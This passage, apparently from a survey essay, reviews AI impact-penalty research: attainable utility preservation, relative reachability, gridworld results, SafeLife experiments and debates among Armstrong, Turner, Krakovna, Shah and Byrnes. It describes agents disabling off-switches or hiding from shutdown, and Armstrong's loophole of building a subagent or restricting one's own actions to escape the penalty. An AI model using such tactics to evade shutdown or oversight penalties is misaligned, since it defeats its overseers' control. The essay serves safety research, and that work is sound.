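Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and after a no-op the agent could score 10 on each, so the penalty is divided by 20. Pushing a crate into a corner would reduce these scores to 4 and 8, giving a penalty of 6 + 2 = 8, or 0.4 after scaling. With λ = 0.5, the agent would lose 0.2 from its reward. Picking up a master key that raises both scores to 14 would give a penalty of 4 + 4 = 8, so the agent would also lose 0.2.

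Turner and colleagues penalise increases as well as decreases in the agent's ability to pursue goals because of shutdown, even though getting better at pursuing the right goal seems good. If the designers are about to switch the agent off, doing nothing leads to a score of roughly zero on every goal, and hiding from them raises all those scores. AUP therefore penalises hiding heavily, which a penalty on decreases alone would not do.

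The experiments tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in five gridworlds. The default settings were 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals and a penalty weight of λ = 0.67. The planning version had a perfect model and looked nine steps ahead, while the model-free version learned by trial and error and compared only single actions. The experiments also included relative reachability in its original form, which uses an inaction baseline and penalises only decreases in reachability.

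| Gridworld | What the agent should avoid | AUP, planning | AUP, model-free | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Damage | Bumping into a pacing human | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Correction | Disabling its own off-switch | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Offset | Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a worker | Pass | Pass | Pass |

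In Options, as few as five random goals were enough. If the agent's ability to pursue one goal were unrelated to its ability to pursue another, Turner and colleagues would have expected to need an enormous number of them before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects".

The model-free agent fails Correction because shutdown comes after a delay, so the agent can do nothing for one step and still disable the switch on the next. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250, and doing nothing now is worth 249. The difference is only 1, even though the full 250 depends on avoiding shutdown. The planning agent simulates doing nothing for several steps, which ends in shutdown, so it gives disabling the switch a large penalty.

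When Turner and colleagues changed the planning version to penalise only decreases, it failed the Correction test too. It failed Offset with an inaction baseline, and Correction and Interference with a starting-state baseline. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and also penalised increases. On this evidence, the baseline and the treatment of increases matter more than whether the penalty counts states or goals.

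Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary score to zero. Finishing the task therefore always incurred a penalty of exactly λ, and the agent never finished if λ was above 1. It seemed to Turner and colleagues that designers could lower λ until the agent became effective. That worked in these gridworlds, but Armstrong and Levinstein had warned about this procedure, and nothing in AUP rules out a sudden jump in the agent's impact as λ falls.

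### Larger environments and future tasks

Relative reachability and AUP both had follow-ups in 2020. In its exact form, relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is infeasible in a large environment. The AUP follow-up tested the method in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) had written in *SafeLife 1.0* that both methods needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

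In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) with a single auxiliary goal. They let an agent explore at random, trained a neural network to compress each screen into one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. Side effects were disturbances to patterns of green cells, which the task reward ignored. When the task was to build patterns, AUP had 27.8% of the side effects of an ordinary agent. In a version where new cells appeared at random, it had 39% of the side effects and earned 111% of the reward. The results were weaker on two other tasks. With more green cells to avoid, AUP had 63% of the side effects and earned less reward. When the task was to remove red cells, it had about three quarters of the side effects.

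These figures come from the same levels the agents had trained on. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, though AUP still did better than the ordinary agent even when every episode used a new level. At high values of λ, the AUP agent stopped moving. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, the opposite of the pattern in the gridworlds, and Turner and colleagues couldn't explain why. They advised developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty.

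In a follow-up, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) tried to derive the penalty from a reason for caring about side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* rewards the agent for remaining able to carry out an unknown later task. This reward alone leads to interference, since an agent that might later need the sushi has a reason to take it. The paper therefore adds an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing so far. If the real agent needs n steps to complete the later task and the reference agent needs n′, the reward is γ^max(n, n′), so the real agent gains nothing by being able to finish sooner than the reference agent. In worlds without randomness, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability. In the sushi test, the agent interfered in every episode without the reference agent and in none with it. A neural-network approximation, which larger environments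 would require, interfered in 5% of episodes.

The paper also changed Krakovna's position on baselines. Suppose an agent has to leave a house to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under stepwise inaction, the agent gets the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues recommended comparing with inaction from the beginning, which gives the agent a reason to close it.

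But that baseline also gives an agent a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that whether an agent should undo an effect depends on the purpose of its task. The agent should close a door it opened only to get to the shop, but it should not undo the vase's rescue, which was the purpose of the task. Krakovna and colleagues had suggested rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays completed. Lindner and colleagues reply that a reward large enough to prevent unwanted offsetting could also outweigh real side effects, that many tasks have no clear moment of completion, and that the reward would give the agent a new reason to avoid shutdown. They consider offsetting an unsolved problem. Armstrong's criticisms of AUP and of the sushi and vase cases also concern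 what the measures leave out.

Lindner and colleagues give another example in which the size of a change is a poor guide to its harm. An AI running a chemical plant can choose between different reactions, and its penalty depends on the mass of waste. The AI may then choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Changing λ doesn't help, because the plant either shuts down or risks releasing the toxic waste. They also expect some penalties to become harder to use as AIs get better at prediction. In a chaotic environment, an AI that can foresee the distant results of every small movement will find that all its actions have a large impact. They suggest, among other things, that the AI should ask its designer for feedback when the penalty is high.

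### Impact penalties in 2025 and 2026

In his 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner presented AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and said that he had no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power. Naiff and Goel explain that reachability measures have a weakness, because a sufficiently powerful agent can change the world a great deal and still be able to reach all the states it could reach before.

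More recent work tends to use low impact as one component of a larger design. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to humans, preserving their access to the off-switch, telling the truth, keeping its impact low and doing its task. It measures impact with a version of AUP that uses the agent's beliefs. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, May 2026) adapts AUP's penalty to language-model agents, replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from any kind of evaluator.

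*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (November 2026), a paper on Geoffrey Hinton's idea that AI should care for people as a mother cares for a child, makes a more basic criticism. It notes that AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options. Its alternative treats avoiding harm to the person in the AI's care as a constraint that the AI's other objectives can't outweigh. An agent's options and a person's options often shrink together, as when a vase breaks, but a robot that locks someone in a room and keeps the key loses very few of its own options.

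Side effects remain common. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 simulated office tasks and found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of those that achieved the user's goal. Unauthorised changes were most frequent when the request was ambiguous, but their rate still averaged 8.4% on unambiguous tasks designed to make such mistakes easy. The benchmark defines in advance which changes the user has authorised and counts any others as damage, rather than using a general impact measure. That is practical in a simulated office, but Armstrong, Krakovna and Turner were looking for a penalty that would work when nobody could write such a list.

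## Why "low impact" can itself become ambiguous

An impact penalty is meant to keep an AI safe when its goal becomes ambiguous. But designers also develop and test their definitions of low impact in familiar situations, so those definitions could fail in the same new situations as the goal. Armstrong made this point explicitly in 2022, and an early form of it appears near the end of his first paper on low impact.

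### A rule that permits nuclear war

Armstrong and Levinstein wanted low-impact AIs to be able to have a large effect when people asked for one. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it. A low-impact AI would not aim the laser, because saving the planet is a large effect. They therefore split the job between two AIs, Alice and Bob. Each computes one of the laser's two coordinates and is designed to consider only possible worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses without the second coordinate, so each AI can give the correct number and still count as low-impact. People then combine the two numbers and hit the asteroid.

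The trick fails if the AIs are robots that can walk around, because each will see that the other is on. To fix this, Armstrong and Levinstein suggested that Alice could work out general rules of low impact, such as "don't take over the world", for worlds where Bob is off, and extend them to worlds where Bob is on. But the rule "if Bob is off, nothing happens, and if Bob is on, a nuclear war starts" fits the worlds where Bob is off equally well.

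This rule looks contrived, but they knew of no easy way to exclude such rules. They compared the difficulty to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Until that date, every emerald examined is both green and grue. "Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date, but someone whose basic words were "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Simplicity depends on the vocabulary here, as it did for candidate rewards.

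In 2022 Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, put a similar puzzle to Armstrong. Suppose someone wants a high bank balance. One candidate reward always gives a higher score to a high balance, while another gives a higher score to a low one once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. After that point the two are opposites, so no mixture can satisfy both. Armstrong proposed ignoring such sudden reversals unless there is some hint of one, because someone who really wanted the reversal would probably have left a trace, such as a plan to cash out.

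That seems right for the blockchain, whose length has nothing to do with how much money people want. Armstrong admitted that we use human judgement to see this. The judgement is harder in the asteroid case, since a second powerful AI could well change which actions are safe. Alice can't ignore that AI, so she would need to know which differences between the two kinds of world matter to people.

### Power that the penalty doesn't count

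A powerful AI is more likely to find a case where the formula for impact fails to capture the idea behind it than to adopt the nuclear-war rule by accident. AUP penalises an action for changing how well the agent itself could pursue the auxiliary goals. In early 2020 Armstrong pointed out that the agent could build a second agent, whose abilities don't appear in the formula.

In his example, from a post called *Appendix*, a robot has to press a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and a robot that enters one gains the permanent ability to jump anywhere, which stands for becoming very powerful. The single auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach. With a discount factor of 0.9, this goal is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, to a robot two moves from a teleporter, and 0.9² = 0.81 to a robot one move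 away. The penalty therefore discourages the robot from moving closer, and if it is large enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter.

Suppose the robot can build a helper from parts beside it. It stays two moves from a teleporter while it works, so its own score on the auxiliary goal doesn't change. Once the helper is running, the robot does nothing forever. This is the same as the no-op, so its penalty is then zero. The helper goes straight to the teleporter and jumps to the blue button. This beats walking if the walk would take at least three turns longer than building the helper.

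The first robot can keep its score the same even after building a powerful helper that could carry it to the red button. It does this by programming the helper to assist or hinder it by exactly the right amount. To use this loophole, the robot must also give up some control over the helper, because the power of a helper that obeyed every order would count as the robot's own.

Designers could try to include the helper's abilities in the penalty, but they would have to define what counts as a helper. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong compares a helper robot with a boulder that the agent sends rolling. The laws of physics keep the boulder on its path and also make the robot follow its program. It seems sensible to ask what the robot could have done instead, but not to ask this about the boulder, and it is hard to say exactly why. One reader compared the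 problem to deciding who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase, which depends on his age, among other things. Turner replied that responsibility was a distraction and that the concept of impact was quite simple.

The agent can also reduce the penalty without a helper, by restricting its own future actions, because the penalty depends on what it could do in future. In another of Armstrong's examples, the agent gets a penalty for coming closer to a red button, and the short route to its goal passes right beside it. If the agent first disables its ability to turn while walking, it can take the short route without a penalty because it can't step onto the button, so a rule against being *able* to press the button ends up only preventing the agent from pressing it.

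This version penalises only gains in ability. AUP also penalises losses, which makes evasion harder, and a large set of auxiliary goals adds many more constraints. But the agent only has to reduce the penalty, and Armstrong found arrangements that satisfied both kinds of penalty in his small worlds. He expected a more intelligent agent to find them in larger ones.

Some other measures are less vulnerable to this problem. The "twenty billion questions" measure depends on whether the world has changed, no matter who changed it, so the AI gains no advantage by using a helper. Relative reachability also mostly avoids the problem if it uses the plain inaction baseline. With the stepwise baseline, which did best in Krakovna's gridworlds, the penalty disappears as soon as the first agent stops acting.

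Turner called the objection the main open problem in impact measurement. He saw it as a design flaw that a better formula might fix without any information about human values. Later in 2020 he proposed penalising an agent for becoming better able to pursue its own task, instead of some auxiliary goal. An agent might become more powerful without getting better at an auxiliary goal, so a penalty based on that goal could miss the change, but a penalty based on the agent's own task would apply whenever it got better at that task.

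Armstrong replied that the agent could still hide the helper's construction by programming the helper's first turn. If the agent finishes the helper on schedule, the helper holds the agent back for one turn and then pursues the task. If the agent pauses for a turn during construction, the helper starts on the task as soon as it is finished. Both routes have the same expected reward, so no step of the construction scores better than doing nothing. Turner broadly agreed that agents could defeat AUP by restricting their own future actions. He thought that the problem had persisted was some evidence of its difficulty, but he still expected a solution.

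Armstrong argued in 2022 that attainable utility and power coincide in typical environments but diverge in extreme ones. On this view, AUP has the same problem as the CoinRun agent, and the solution is an AI that extrapolates the concept of power instead of applying the formula. Armstrong and Gorman claimed that this would make low-impact AIs possible, and that concept extrapolation could help other safety methods in the same way. Their claim depends on an AI being able to extrapolate the concept of power, which is much harder than extrapolating the goal of CoinRun.

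A penalty can also fail without any scheming by the agent. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on an AI alignment wiki, considers a penalty that counts how many things an action affects. In a weak AI's crude model of the world, moving a cup affects little besides the cup and the table. A more capable AI learns that every movement slightly affects every particle its influence can reach. All its actions then incur the same maximum penalty, so the penalty no longer affects its choices, although the AI may have passed every test in training. A penalty on moving atoms could likewise drop to zero when the AI adopts a model that contains only quarks. Both are cases of model splintering that affect the concept of impact.

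### Does "large" depend on human values?

Turner's hope was to repair the formula without using human values. In 2021 Armstrong argued that no such repair could be enough for a very powerful AI. He was opposing the plan of first making an AI that can safely do anything at all, such as copying a strawberry, and giving it human values afterwards. His argument has roughly four premises:

1. A powerful AI that can act on the world will affect it whatever it does.
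2. The physical size of an effect is a poor guide to its importance.
3. Human values therefore determine which effects count as "large" or "dangerous".
4. To avoid dangerous effects in unfamiliar situations, the AI has to extend those values to them.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and Armstrong and Levinstein had already accepted it. To address it, they proposed counting only the effects that the AI could predict, but this helps less as AIs get better at prediction.

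For the second premise, Armstrong imagines an AI that realises its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing everyone alive would move far less mass, but we wouldn't want the AI to do that to correct the orbits. One reader objected that people aren't indifferent to large physical changes such as the weather. The reader argued that we leave the weather to luck because we can't control it, and that we would care a great deal if someone could steer a hurricane. Armstrong answered that we would hardly mind if the same weather arrived six days later. If anything, the objection makes the AI's task harder, because a capable AI would have to judge many effects that people have never had to consider.

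The orbits example is a good objection to measures of physical change but a weak one to AUP, because a shift a billion years away barely alters what an agent can achieve, especially if the agent discounts the future. Challenging AUP requires a different counterexample. In a comment on Krakovna's *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), Armstrong wrote that impact measures need "more semantic structure", meaning information about what things are. For example, it is bad if a car kills a pedestrian, but fine if it scares a pigeon off the road.

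The sushi and vase tests illustrate the same need. Taking an object off the belt is wrong for the sushi, which someone wants to eat, but right for the vase, which someone wants to keep. The movement itself doesn't distinguish the two cases, so the designers did so by rewarding the robot for rescuing the vase.

Krakovna replied that a good deviation measure can distinguish the pedestrian from the pigeon, because killing a person removes more options than startling a bird. Koen Holtman, another researcher, asked whether such a measure could also rank running over one human, several pigeons or several cats the way people would want. Krakovna agreed that impact measures were unlikely to do this without any information about human preferences, but she thought an AI might learn much of it without explicit instruction, by observing how people have arranged the world.

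Turner thought an impact measure could stop an AI from seeking catastrophic power without information about what things mean to people, but that fully preventing ordinary side effects would require that information. If an AI breaks a vase on the other side of the planet, for instance, its own options hardly change. The same problem weakens Krakovna's reply, since a stranger's death may also leave the AI's options almost unchanged.

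The strongest evidence against the third premise comes from the AUP gridworlds, where random auxiliary goals produced cautious behaviour although nobody had told the agent what people value. But those worlds had few objects and few ways for an agent's options to diverge from what people care about. Outside them, it seems hard to avoid relying on values. Arbital describes an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate unchanged. To prevent this, its designers could exempt the consequences of a successful cure from the penalty, but that would also exempt a cure that replicates itself and consumes the biosphere. People see at once which consequences are acceptable, but they use their values to judge this.

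Arbital suggests drawing the line without values by allowing only consequences that most ways of doing the task would have. Most ways of painting cars pink lead people to notice that their cars are pink, and very few release self-replicating machines. But if an AI is shutting down a nuclear power station, people want it to prevent a radiation leak, even if a typical shutdown would cause a small one.

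### The reply from Shah and Byrnes

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, granted that "large" and "dangerous" depend on human values. He had earlier doubted that an impact measure with no information about values could rule out human extinction and still allow most current uses of AI. He noted that the Go program AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe if people had cared intensely about being the best at board games. But he considered Armstrong's conclusion weak. He argued that an AI's builders don't necessarily have to supply all human values, because any superintelligent AI will know a lot about them, as GPT-3 already did. The AI could act as a well-meaning human assistant would, and ask when it was unsure.

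Steven Byrnes took a similar view. He imagined an AI that wants to make him a cup of tea and reliably avoids anything people would find even borderline unacceptable. In a trolley problem, where every option harms someone, it would do nothing and leave the decision to its supervisor. Armstrong replied that even making tea involves trade-offs, and that an AI that could tell which ones were acceptable would already have almost all human preferences.

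Byrnes thought this treated values as a long list in which every item takes separate work to install. An AI could watch many YouTube videos and form a decent concept of what people widely regard as uncontroversial. Its builders would then have to connect its motivation to that one concept. More complicated norms would require more videos, but no more work on the motivation. Learning one person's exact preferences, including the odd edge cases, would take much more.

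This is a good answer to the argument about tea. It also shows that the fourth premise is too strong, because an AI can avoid a situation it recognises as unfamiliar without working out how good that situation would be. However, the concept of "uncontroversial" also comes from training data. Another commenter warned that an AI searching for plans that meet such a standard would tend to find ones that satisfy it as written but violate something nobody had thought to include.

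Armstrong then narrowed his claim, writing that the key issue was whether an AI could be genuinely low-impact, meaning that it wouldn't move the world towards situations where human preferences are ambiguous. He asked what the AI should do if its actions will determine which of two advanced AI designs people deploy, when both would lead to unfamiliar situations. Doing nothing doesn't avoid the problem if it also favours one of the designs.

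Shah answered that the AI should explain the two possibilities to people and let them choose. If their choice would depend on the order of the questions, it should ask them how they want to be asked. If that failed too, it could pick at random or take an average, and if there was no time to ask, it should make its best guess. He expected most such cases to be unlikely, solvable by deferring to people, or not very important. Byrnes similarly proposed that the AI should treat "pushing the world into uncharted territory" as unacceptable until a human approved the plan. Both proposals rely on the AI asking people, and it is difficult to turn an AI's internal confusion into a question that a human can understand.

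Turner faced a version of the same problem when a listener, in the discussion of his September 2021 AXRP interview, asked whether "low impact" breaks down if people use what they learn from a low-impact AI to build a high-impact one. The reply, evidently Turner's since it defends "the concept I spelled out", was that the first AI would have done nothing bad to people, and that people would be responsible for the second. He wasn't optimistic, though, about designing AIs with explicit low-impact objectives. He thought such objectives might work in small deployments, where a faulty robot would wander to a distant part of a warehouse instead of smashing furniture, but he doubted their use for high-impact AI.

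Turner later added a more general warning to one of his 2020 essays on AUP. He now thinks a reward function doesn't specify an AI's goals, because rewards only shape the AI during training. If he's right, subtracting a penalty from the reward may not produce an agent that aims for low impact, just as rewarding the coin in CoinRun didn't produce an agent that aimed for the coin.

### Is the fallback circular?

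If Armstrong's argument is right, low impact seems to be a circular solution. The AI needs a fallback because it can't tell how its goal extends to a new situation. But to use low impact as the fallback, it has to tell how "impact" extends to that situation. If that depends on human values, the AI needs the same kind of extrapolation it was trying to avoid.

Armstrong's 2021 research plan, in *Research projects*, starts with a cruder kind of caution, in which an agent learns to avoid side effects by analysing the typical features of its environments. He expected this agent to be far too conservative at first. An AI surgeon, for example, might hurt its patients so that they had as much pain after the operation as patients usually do. Researchers would then try to make the agent less conservative while keeping most of its caution. Building the initial agent requires little knowledge of values,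 but making it less conservative requires some way to learn that people welcome less pain.

Arbital proposes another partial solution. For a limited task, designers might list the few side effects they want to allow, such as more people being alive after a cancer cure, and have the AI minimise the rest. Or the measure could rank a plan's effects by size, so that human operators know which ones to check. The measure would then have to detect every important effect, but people would judge whether each one was good.

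In his 2020 essay on model splintering, Armstrong suggested that low-impact designs may have to deal with only some of the ambiguity. He compared this to a robot that sorts rubes and bleggs in a factory. If workers remove the unusual objects first, the robot doesn't need a complete theory of what makes something a rube, only a way to handle the few they miss. A low-impact AI might similarly have to settle whether a helper's power counts as its own, but not what "power" means in every possible universe. This is less reassuring for a very powerful AI, which can create unusual cases for itself, as the robot in the corridor did when it built its helper.
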